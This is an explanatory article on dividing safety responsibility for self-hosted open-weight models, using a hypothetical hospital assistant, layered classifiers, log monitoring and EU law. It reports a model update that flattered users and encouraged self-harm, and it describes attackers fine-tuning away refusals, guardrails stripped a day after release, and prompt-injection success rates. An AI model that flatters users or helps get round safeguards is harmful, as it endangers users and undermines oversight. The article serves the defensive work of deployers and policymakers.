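# Safety responsibility for open-weight models behind external guardrails

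## The layers and the parties in a self-hosted deployment

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and pass it on. Examples include Llama from Meta, Qwen from Alibaba and gpt-oss from OpenAI. People often call such models open source, but Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard University, reserves that term for releases that also include the training data and code. Open-weight models are widely used. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited by Hall (2026) in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

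Self-hosting, or running an open-weight model on one's own machines, changes who looks after its safety. The developer, the organisation that trained the model and released its weights, has usually taught it to decline certain requests. This behaviour, called refusal, is part of the weights. Guardrails are any protections outside the weights that check, block or change what goes in or comes out. The deployer, the organisation that runs the model in a service and decides what surrounds it, is responsible for supplying them.

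### What a developer's service includes

A hypothetical hospital group gives its staff an assistant that answers questions about drugs and procedures, drafts discharge letters and looks up hospital policies. Staff send it 100,000 requests a day. The assistant only writes text, so it cannot order a drug or change a record. Because staff paste patient details into their questions, the group wants to run the model on its own servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists this control over sensitive data among the benefits of open weights.

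The group could instead have sent each request over the internet to a developer's service. The same model is sometimes available both ways. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI can keep selling access to a model whose weights are free to download, an analyst told Scientific American (*China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). But the protections around the model differ a good deal between the two options.

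| Protection | Calling the developer's service | Running the weights oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The developer maintains them | They come with the weights, and later changes to the weights can weaken them |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | The developer can run them for every customer | None, until the deployer installs some |
| Watching for misuse and closing accounts | The developer can do this across all its customers | The deployer does this, for its own users only |
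| Repairs | The developer can change the model for everyone at once | The deployer has to hear of a new version, test it and install it |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that some businesses would need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own service. The company called it a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems and decide for themselves how to keep them safe. According to an OpenAI help page, the company does not receive data sent to self-hosted copies of the models and gives no hands-on support for them.

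Repairs are easy to overlook in that table. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it served only from its own machines. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the old version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which nobody could recall. If someone found a comparable fault in the hospital's model, the developer could publish a corrected version the same week, but the hospital would keep running the faulty version until its own IT department installed the new one.

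Self-hosting does give the deployer ways to look for signs of trouble. The gpt-oss models show their full chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and anyone running the weights can also record the model's internal computations. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that monitoring either one can be unreliable.

### One request through the hospital's stack

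The hospital's stack, meaning the model's refusals and all the guardrails in the order they run, consists of an input classifier, the model and an output classifier. A log records every exchange, and a small team reviews part of it.

At two in the morning, a nurse asks the assistant how much paracetamol it takes to damage the liver of a 50-kilogram adult. A patient has just come in after an overdose.

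The question goes first to the input classifier. This is a guard model, which its maker has trained or its operator has instructed to label text as allowed or not allowed under a policy. It receives the question and any context the hospital sends with it, such as earlier messages or the job title on the nurse's account. It can pass the question on, stop it, or pass it on with a flag for the reviewers. No answer exists yet, so the classifier judges only the input, and somebody planning to harm themselves might use the same words as the nurse. The hospital decides in its policy whether to allow the question, and for a tool that only clinical staff can open, it should probably do so.

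The model comes next. Its larger input consists of the hospital's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the system has looked up, and the question. It can answer, answer in part, or refuse. A refusal is ordinary text, so unless something downstream recognises it, the hospital cannot count how often the model refuses or tell whether it is refusing nurses who have good reasons to ask.

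The output classifier then checks the draft answer, usually together with the question. This is the first chance for anything outside the model to assess its output, which matters when a harmless-looking question produces a harmful reply. The classifier can release the answer, withhold it or replace it with a standard message. It cannot control what the nurse does with the answer afterwards.

The log records the question, the answer, both classifiers' verdicts, the account and the time. Reviewing the log is part of monitoring, which means recording and reviewing use, during or after the exchange, to find failures and act on them. In this hospital, the review happens hours or days later, too late to stop the answer. But reviewers can compare requests, which a classifier that handles them one at a time cannot do. For example, twenty questions from one account about how the wards count their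 opioids may each look innocent. Reviewers who notice the series can suspend the account, tighten a classifier or go to the ward and ask about it.

An assistant that could take actions as well as write text would need more than this. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including an AI agent's permissions and the isolated environment in which it runs.

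### Who holds which controls

No single party controls all of these layers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, names model providers, adapters, hosting services and application builders as parties with different means of control. The hospital's case involves two more, the maker of the guard model and the user.

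The developer has its greatest influence before release. It selects the training data, trains the model to refuse certain requests, decides what to test and document, and chooses how to release the weights. Z.AI, for instance, let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model first, then widened access, and published the full weights last. After release, the developer can still publish new versions and advice and set licence terms, but the terms are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites an allegation that military users used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it, and concludes that legal terms offer little practical security once the weights are public.

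Anyone who fine-tunes the weights (trains them further on new examples) or otherwise changes them after release is a modifier. Modifiers can strengthen refusals, remove them, or damage them by accident. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets has eroded models' safety training. If the hospital group trained its model on 10,000 old discharge letters to improve the model's style, it would become a modifier as well as a deployer, and it could no longer assume that the developer's published test results apply to its model.

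The maker of the guard model determines what the classifier can recognise, but not necessarily what it should flag. OpenAI offers two open-weight guard models called gpt-oss-safeguard, and the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* recommends them for classifying content against a policy that the deployer supplies. A hospital that uses them is therefore responsible for errors caused by a badly drafted policy, while errors in reading the policy come from the guard model. OpenAI made these guard models by fine-tuning gpt-oss, so a hospital that put them around gpt-oss would be checking a model with a closely related one.

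"Hosting company" can mean two things. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub distribute weights, and they can take down a model or require a description of it. Other companies rent out computers to run a model on, or run it for their customers, and they control the machines and who can access them. The hospital group downloads its model from the first kind of company and doesn't need the second because it owns its servers.

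The deployer decides nearly everything else, including which model and version to run, which guardrails to use, how strict to make them, who gets an account, how long to keep the log and who reads it. The user controls only what to ask and what to do with the answer. How much blame each party should carry when something goes wrong is a separate, unsettled dispute.

### A hostile user and a hostile holder of the weights

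Much of the writing on open weights treats external guardrails as weak, and they don't stop an adversary who holds the weights. Casper and colleagues call filters "trivial for users with access to the model to disable", where "users" means people who have the weights themselves. Someone who has downloaded a model and wants it to do harm can run it without a classifier and can also train the refusals away.

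The hospital's nurse, a careless clerk, a staff member with bad intentions and an outsider with a stolen password all reach the model through a text box, while the classifiers run on a server they do not control. They may find a request that gets past the guardrails, but they cannot switch the guardrails off.

The measures that count against a hostile holder of the weights come mostly before release, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data or not releasing the weights at all. The hospital can do little, since anyone it keeps out of its own system can download the same model elsewhere. That person doesn't need to be skilled. Tse and colleagues distinguish four tiers of actor, from ordinary users to teams with resources like a developer's, and point out that a capable team can strip a model of its safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download. But guardrails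 can help against a hostile user of an honest deployer's service, and the deployer is the one who can install them.

Treating these cases as one produces statements that are true for one party and false for another. The same framework states, in its discussion of how to judge a release, that "in-use controls at the deployment layer are not available". This is right for the developer but wrong for the hospital, which has two classifiers and a log, and the framework lists deployers among the main remaining levers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) distinguishes the two cases. It says that anyone with the weights can trivially disable external safeguards, but that these safeguards protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and give other organisations something to build into their products. Casper and colleagues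 leave content filters out of their list of 16 open problems because anyone with the weights can disable them. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means the list has little about the hospital's problem.

A hospital server administrator who turns hostile falls between the cases and could switch off the guardrails for everyone. The defence is ordinary computer security (few administrators and a record of every change), and a better classifier would not help.

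### Counting what gets through

Suppose the hospital's safety team writes 100 requests that the assistant should not fulfil, such as requests for help in taking opioids from ward stock unnoticed. The input classifier flags 80 and lets 20 through, so its recall, the share of harmful requests it catches, is 80%. The team also gives all 100 requests directly to the model, bypassing the classifier. The model refuses 90, so its recall is 90%. The team needs to test each layer on the full set because, in daily operation, a request that the classifier stops never reaches the model, and the log has no record of whether the model would have refused it.

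A second test, using harmless requests, is needed to measure how often the system blocks them by mistake. If the input classifier flags 10 out of 1,000, its false-positive rate is 1%. Nearly all of the hospital's 100,000 daily requests are harmless, so the classifier would block about 1,000 legitimate questions a day. If the model refuses another 5 of the 1,000, the total rises to about 1,500 a day. Every added layer that can block requests increases this number, since a nurse's question goes unanswered if any one layer wrongly blocks it.

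A harmful request, by contrast, has to get past every layer. The team compares its two lists of misses and finds 4 requests on both. The joint miss rate of the classifier and the model, meaning the share of harmful cases that both miss, is therefore 4%. The output classifier stops 3 of the model's answers to those 4 requests, so 1 harmful request in 100 gets through.

When safeguards are layered, if one fails, the next may still succeed. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach defence in depth and draws it as stacked slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025 showed that attackers with ten attempts at planting hostile instructions in a model's input still succeeded about half the time, which was good reason to want more than one safeguard.

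Layered safeguards depend on the layers missing different requests, and recall figures do not show whether they do. If the hospital's classifier has a recall of 80% and its model has a recall of 90%, both could miss anywhere from 0 to 10 of every 100 harmful requests. The number is 0 if the model refuses everything that the classifier lets through. It is 10 if every request that gets past the model also gets past the classifier, in which case the classifier stops nothing that the model would not have refused anyway.

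## Deciding who answers for each layer

In the hospital's test, 1 harmful request in 100 got past every layer. If that happened on a ward, the hospital could blame the developer for the model's answer, the developer could blame the hospital for how it used the model, and both could blame the maker of the guard model. People who write about open-weight models disagree about whether the developer should be responsible, the deployer should be, or each party should answer for its own part. Whoever answers for a layer has to show that it works and act when it fails. This responsibility is separate from legal liability, which has its own rules.

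### The case for the developer

Release is the only step that nobody can reverse. A developer that regrets releasing a model can only stop offering the download, which slows the spread, and publish a safer model in the hope that people switch, as the UK AI Security Institute suggests. No common standard governs the decision to release, and *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

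Someone who wants to remove the protections built into a model's weights can do so quickly. Even training designed to resist tampering can be undone in minutes with a few dozen examples, according to the institute. Amazon released the open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026. By the next day, people were sharing versions with the safeguards circumvented, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), an article on a German website about AI.

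The developer also has the most influence over what the model knows. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. A hospital cannot rerun that stage. The UK AI Security Institute, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data could be more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added later. The institute's researchers consider filtering one of the two most important measures for open-weight models, along with audits in which the auditor has full access to the model, though they describe their ratings as best guesses.

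Some developers do this work. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss. Before releasing the larger model, OpenAI also fine-tuned it as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology and in hacking, and concluded that the result stayed below the company's threshold for high capability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. However, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the model probably retains much of what K3 had learned about hacking.

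This argument is strong for weapons knowledge but weaker for the medical knowledge a hospital needs. Casper and colleagues conclude from current studies that filtering builds durable safeguards when it removes a whole field of science, but not when it targets simpler behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. The value of filtering is also uncertain where harmful and useful knowledge overlap. A hospital's model needs training data on paracetamol poisoning, even though the same facts could help someone cause it.

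### The case for the deployer

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make this argument about misuse in general. One of their examples is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The text of such an email can read like any other, because the malicious content is in the linked page or attached file, which the model is not given when it writes the email. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They conclude that defences against misuse must be mainly outside the model.

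The hospital has much of the context that the model lacks, such as who is asking and on which ward. Traditional safety engineers routinely account for such context. For a self-driving car, they look at the road layout, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts this with work on large language models, which typically considers a model apart from any particular use.

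Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that responsibility depends on who makes the decisions. He writes that people decide which data a model can reach, which tools it can use and whether it can act without approval; the model does not. Many of those people work for whoever builds the product. If an AI agent proposes deleting an article from a website, the site's software determines whether the agent has permission, whether anyone can restore the article and whether a record remains. By the same reasoning, the hospital would take on more responsibility if it let its assistant order drugs, even though the model's weights had not changed.

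Buytaert uses Drupal as his comparison. If someone runs a fraudulent website on Drupal, that person, not the Drupal project, is responsible for the fraud. But the project is responsible for how it handles flaws in its code. When someone reports a flaw privately, the project's security team keeps the report confidential while it prepares a fix, then tells site owners to upgrade.

Both essays hold others responsible alongside the deployer. Buytaert makes developers responsible for testing and release decisions, distribution platforms for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. Buytaert also accepts that if a model made mass-casualty attacks much easier, its release could be the last time anyone had meaningful control. Narayanan and Kapoor want models to refuse to produce material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual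 images of children. They would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, and they think that because developers profit from beneficial uses, developers morally owe part of the cost of harmful ones.

Some of the defences Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind have nothing to do with AI. Email scanners, for example, catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. The hospital's equivalents are the locked drug cabinet and the end-of-shift drug count, which can expose a thief whether or not the assistant helped.

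### How the two sides answer each other

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different harms in mind. Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who hold the weights. Buytaert mostly discusses products, and explicitly excludes "ordinary product failure, fraud, or abuse" from the catastrophes that might justify blocking a release. The hospital's likely failures are ordinary in this sense, which supports the deployer's side of the argument, at least on who should act first.

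There is still a good argument for holding the developer responsible, because a deployer cannot judge parts of a model's development that it cannot see. NVIDIA says in its card for Kimi K3 that testing both the parts and the whole system is essential before deployment, but it lists as undisclosed the size of the training data, how Moonshot collected the data and how Moonshot tested the model. A hospital can observe how the model behaves on the requests it thinks to try, but it can't find out what the model learned from. The developer, in turn, cannot see the hospital's staff, patients or logs.

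In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This seems right, but someone still has to decide where each measure belongs.

### Dividing the work along the supply chain

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* sorts 15 measures under the headings Prevent, Detect and Respond, and lists who should take the lead on each and who should support them. The non-profit drew it up after a workshop it held with GitHub in April 2024.

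Each party can address sexual images of people who have not consented to them in the way its position allows. The developer can screen its training data, a modifier can add filters, a hosting service can act against models built for the purpose, and an application developer can give people a way to report an image. In the hospital example, the scheme makes the developer responsible for choosing the training data. It makes modifiers and application developers like the hospital responsible for the safety measures for a particular use, such as the two classifiers.

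The scheme assigns responsibility more clearly for prevention than for detection and response. Ten of the 15 measures are preventive, and a single type of party leads eight of those. Two or three types share the lead on each of the five measures for detection and response. For example, developers, hosting services and application developers should all set up channels for reporting incidents. Partnership on AI warns that responsibilities can be missed in a complex supply chain, and sharing the lead makes that more likely because each party can assume that another is handling the task.

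The 15 measures are weakest on repair, since none makes developers responsible for correcting a fault in weights they have already released. The nearest one concerns when to withdraw a model, but Partnership on AI notes that a developer cannot, in effect, shut down the systems other people have built with it.

### What developers say they hand over

Developers' own documents leave much of the safety work to the deployer. OpenAI's card for gpt-oss says that businesses will sometimes need extra safeguards, and that the models do not replace a medical professional and are not intended for diagnosing or treating disease. It also reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6% on HealthBench, a test built from realistic health conversations, close to the 59.8% of o3, one of the company's best closed models at the time. A hospital could reasonably find this score encouraging, but the warning still leaves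 the hospital responsible for showing that the model can safely be used to answer nurses' questions about drugs.

Moonshot AI asks for much less. Its licence for Kimi K3 supplies the model and its outputs "as is", without any warranty, and excludes liability for claims arising from their use. Users must obey the law, but the other conditions cover copyright notices, large revenues and displaying the model's name, and none concerns testing, supervision or safeguards. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists a separate licence for the newer model, so a deployer that upgrades has to check the terms again.

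Amazon's terms for Ergo contain many more conditions. Amazon (2026) advertises open weights by reporting that customers say they "put them in control of their AI", but the licence, as KIberblick describes it, also makes deployers responsible for safety. Amazon did not design or test Ergo for uses that count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and anyone who builds such a system bears the risk alone. For consequential medical decisions, the deployer must provide human oversight, testing and notices to users. Deliberately circumventing the model's safeguards breaches the licence. A hospital that ran Ergo would therefore have to take several precautions that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 would not require.

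Makers of guard models also leave important work to the deployer. Partnership on AI cites Llama Guard, an openly available guard model from Meta, as an example of the tools that developers can offer to people building on their models. The deployer still has to install and connect it. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer also has to write the policy.

The same weights can reach users with very different protection. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, where a filter was active, and on another company's machines, where the official weights ran without a filter. The second setup resembles a hospital running the model without adding any safeguards. The audit cannot isolate the filter's effect, because the model also reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service but not on the other company's machines.

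### A procedure for naming one party

A deployer can turn Partnership on AI's three headings into questions and ask them about one failure at a time.

1. Describe the failure so precisely that two people would agree on whether it had happened. "The model is unsafe" is too vague. "The model tells a member of staff how to take opioids from ward stock unnoticed" is precise enough.
2. Ask who could have prevented the failure, who could notice it and who could repair it. Include outsiders, and write down what each of them would have to do.
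3. Name one accountable party. It must be able to act on the failure and have a duty to do so, under an employment contract, a supply contract or the law. If several parties qualify, choose the one that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, a rule that Narayanan and Kapoor mention as the "least cost avoider principle". Inside an organisation, name a post rather than a department.
4. State what evidence that party owes, to whom and how often. A second person should be able to check it without relying on the first person's word.
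5. If a party could repair the failure but has no duty to, record the gap and decide in advance what to do without that party's help.

Under the third step, the developer will rarely be the accountable party in a hospital's own table, even if it could easily have prevented the failure, because the hospital can assign tasks to its chief pharmacist but not to Moonshot. This doesn't determine who deserves the blame, and a regulator with powers over developers might fill in the table differently.

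### Three failures at the hospital

The hospital group applies the procedure to three failures, one each for the model, the guard model and the log.

| Failure | Who could have prevented it | Who could notice it | Who could repair it | Accountable party | Evidence owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers a dangerous request | The developer, through training; the hospital, by testing the model and choosing another | The hospital's testers and log reviewers | The developer, by retraining; the hospital, by containing the fault or changing models | The head of digital services, who approved the model | Test results for the exact version in use, with every miss listed |
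| The guard model misses the request | Its maker, through training; the hospital, with a clearer policy | The hospital's testers and log reviewers | The maker, by retraining; the hospital, by rewriting the policy or changing guard models | The chief pharmacist, who owns the policy | The dated policy, recall and false-positive rate, and what the next layers did with each miss |
| Nobody reads the log | The hospital's management | Internal audit | The hospital's management | The information security manager | A weekly count of exchanges read, problems found and actions taken, which internal audit checks |

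The developer had the first chance to prevent the model from answering a dangerous request. But the hospital's own test showed before launch that the model would answer 10 of the 100 harmful requests, so the head of digital services could not later call such an answer unforeseeable. By approving the model, they chose to rely on the classifiers for those 10 requests. The evidence should therefore show what happened to each one. The table shows who must decide what to do about the one that got through.

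If the developer had published a refusal rate that nobody could reproduce, it would owe the hospital an explanation. The hospital would still have to act first, because its staff would be using the assistant in the meantime.

To find out whether a miss comes from the policy or the guard model, the chief pharmacist can give the request and the policy to two colleagues who did not write the policy. If they can't agree that the policy forbids the request, the wording needs work. If both find it plainly forbidden, the guard model has misapplied the policy. Suppose 12 of the input classifier's 20 misses come from the wording. The pharmacist can rewrite those passages and run the test again, including the harmless requests, since a broader policy may block more of them. The other eight misses may require a different guard model. It makes sense for one person to be accountable for both kinds of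 error, since the hospital can change the policy or replace the guard model without changing the assistant's weights.

Only the hospital can answer for the unread log. This neglect is hard to notice because a log that nobody reads produces no more alarms than a log with nothing wrong in it, and the person who neglected it is the least likely to report it. The table therefore makes internal audit responsible for detecting it.

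The hospital must also make sure that the review it assigns is feasible. A reviewer who spends a minute on each exchange gets through about 400 in a working day, or 0.4% of the hospital's traffic. The input classifier wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless questions a day, and reading those alone would occupy more than two people full-time. If the hospital has one part-time reviewer and a rule that "the security team reviews the log", it has made the team accountable for more reading than it can do. A better rule would state how many exchanges the team reads each week and how it selects them.

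### When the only party able to repair a fault has no duty to

Six weeks after launch, a reviewer finds that the hospital's assistant sometimes overstates a child's maximum dose when a question names two drugs by brand name. The error comes from the model's weights, and neither classifier flags it because the answer looks just like a correct one. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude reliance on flawed medical advice from their argument and accept that studying the model itself makes sense for such harms.

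In practice, only the developer has the training data and expertise to correct the fault at its source. Under a licence like Kimi K3's, it has no duty to fix the fault or even to reply to the hospital's email. It may well help anyway, since a company that sells access to the same model has a reputation to protect, but the hospital cannot list that goodwill as a safeguard in its table.

The hospital has other options, each with drawbacks. It could fine-tune the model on correct doses, but would then have to repeat its safety tests. It could block questions about children's doses and send staff to the printed formulary, but the wards may value that function. It could move to another model and test the whole stack again, or look for a supplier willing to contract to maintain and repair the current one. It could also switch the assistant off until it has chosen.

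Each of these is a decision about whether to keep running a model with a known fault, so the accountable party should be someone with the authority to switch the assistant off. The evidence should be a dated decision that gives reasons and a review date. The hospital should name this person before launch. Otherwise, when the reviewer finds the dosing error, the assistant will keep answering questions about children while managers work out who is allowed to stop it.

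That arrangement protects the patients, but the hospital pays even if the developer could have avoided the fault cheaply during training. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that no legal tool existed to make developers bear their share of the costs of misuse. A developer has a duty to make repairs only if a law or its contract with the deployer requires them, and naming the developer in a table does not create that duty.

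## What the law assigns to developers, modifiers and deployers

As of early December 2026, the EU's AI Act and the new US state laws on AI mostly regulate how developers document their models and guard against disasters. They do not entitle a hospital that finds a dosing error in its model's weights to a corrected version. Responsibility for an assistant in ordinary use falls mainly on whoever builds the assistant. In the EU, a new directive that takes effect on 9 December 2026 can make the builder pay for injuries without proof of carelessness.

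### What the AI Act asks of developers

The AI Act regulates models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and an AI system is the product that someone builds around a model. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations, which is about what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters. A model of that size is small by current standards, so the models a hospital is likely to consider would qualify.

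Under the Act, a developer that places such a model on the EU market is a "provider". The current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires a provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, tell those who build on the model about its capabilities and limitations, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU also needs a representative there.

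Open-source releases are exempt from some of these duties. If the licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the model, and the weights, architecture and usage information are public, the developer doesn't have to supply either set of documentation or appoint a representative. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. A hospital that builds on an exempt model therefore cannot use this article to demand an account of what the model does badly, which is the information it most needs.

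According to the Commission's FAQ, a model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence allows access, use, modification and distribution "without monetisation", so a free download is not enough. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 sets conditions for users with large revenues, and Amazon's licence for Ergo forbids circumventing the safeguards. Either licence might fail to meet the requirement, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

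The exemption also does not apply if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and so belongs in this class. The Commission can also designate other models. The developer must then supply all the documentation, test the model against attack, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission (2025) states in its guidelines that a developer cannot take a model out of the class by arguing that its safeguards have removed the risk, because safeguards count only towards the duty to reduce it.

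This duty lasts for the whole life of the model, and it is the closest the Act comes to requiring developers to repair a model after release. But systemic risks are specific to the most advanced capabilities and have effects that can spread at scale across the EU market, so the hospital's dosing error would probably not qualify as one.

The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, but those whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office, which supervises these developers for the Commission, has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies.

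### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission did not want everyone who fine-tunes a model to take on a developer's duties, so under its guidelines a modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

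Suppose a company uses 10^21 operations to fine-tune a model that took 3 × 10^24 to train. The fine-tuning takes about 0.03% as much computation as the original training. A third of the original computation would be 10^24 operations, a thousand times what the company used.

The hospital's own fine-tuning would be even smaller. Its 10,000 discharge letters might contain 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, or 10 million in all. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one pass through the letters would take about 6 × 10^18 operations, less than a hundredth of the company's 10^21.

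Developers do not always publish how much computation they used. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other, according to the law firm Freshfields. In the company's case, this would lower the threshold about 30-fold, from 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^22, but the company would still be well below it.

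A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data. This duty may apply even if the modifier keeps the model in-house, because the Commission also treats a model as placed on the market when an organisation uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights.

The test is weak because it measures computing effort, and removing a model's safeguards takes very little. Someone could strip a model of its refusals and republish it using thousands of times less computation than the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that computation is not the only possible criterion, so the Commission could still find that such a change had significantly increased the systemic risk. But the FAQ presents the one-third test as the specific condition, so modifiers who stay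 below it have reason to expect that the Commission will leave them alone. Orrick also notes that the guidelines do not specify what happens when several smaller modifications add up to a third.

### Building or using a system in the EU

The Act defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes. "Provider" also covers an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, even if only for its own use (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A hospital group that buys a finished assistant is therefore a deployer. If it builds one from downloaded weights and two classifiers, it is both the provider and the deployer of that system, while the model's developer remains the provider of the model.

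The main duties for builders and users concern "high-risk" systems. The EU postponed these duties in July 2026 through the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the official dates.

| Rules | Who has to comply | Position in early December 2026 |
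|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | Developers, and modifiers above the threshold | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Helping staff understand AI | Those who build or use systems | In force since February 2025; the Omnibus made the duty lighter |
| Transparency about AI and its output | Those who build or use certain systems | In force since August 2026; the extra time to start marking output, for systems already on sale by then, ended on 2 December |
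| Ban on systems that produce sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | Those who supply systems, and those who use them for this purpose | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage | Those who build or use the systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | Those who build or use the systems | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

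The hospital may already have a transparency duty that its managers overlook. Providers of systems that generate text must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form, except when the system helps with standard editing. An assistant that drafts a whole discharge letter probably does more than edit, so a hospital that built its own should check the final transparency guidelines the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026.

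Whether the assistant is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. A tool that recommends a dose for a particular patient may well be a medical device, unlike one that finds the hospital's policy on visiting hours. Many such devices need an outside body to assess them, and that requirement makes the AI in them high-risk. EU law on medical devices already applies, regardless of the AI Act's timetable. It lets hospitals make devices for their own use, but only under conditions such as having a quality management system and showing that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs.

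Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider will have to manage its system's risks, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and robust. Deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer that changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk will also take on the provider's duties. This could happen if a hospital bought an assistant for drafting letters and then told its wards to use it for triage.

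In that case, the original provider must tell the hospital about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page. The provider can avoid these duties by stating clearly in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital should check for such a statement before buying.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplied the model, covering the information, access and help the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, so a hospital whose self-built assistant was high-risk would need an agreement with the developer of its open-weight model. A licence that supplies the weights "as is" hardly specifies what help the developer will give, and a developer could hardly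 negotiate with everyone who downloads its model. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. A small open-source classifier would be exempt, but gpt-oss-safeguard is harder to place because OpenAI made it from a general-purpose model.

### Who pays for an injury in the EU

Directive 2024/2853, on liability for defective products, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must pass national laws to implement it by that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a hospital must use its contract or other law to recover its own losses from a vendor.

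The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's machines or over the internet. It does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But if a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, an injured person can hold the manufacturer liable for defects in the software and cannot hold the original author liable.

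Suppose a vendor sells the hospital an assistant built on an open-weight model. The assistant overstates a child's dose, a nurse follows the answer and the child is injured. The family can claim against the vendor, even though the error came from weights the vendor did not train. The vendor's contract with the hospital cannot exclude this liability.

The family can also claim against the developer if the developer released the weights commercially. Supplying software for a price is commercial, and so is supplying it in exchange for personal data, with narrow exceptions. It is less clear whether a court would consider the release commercial if the developer gives the weights away but sells access to the same model. If it did, the developer could be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component, alongside the vendor.

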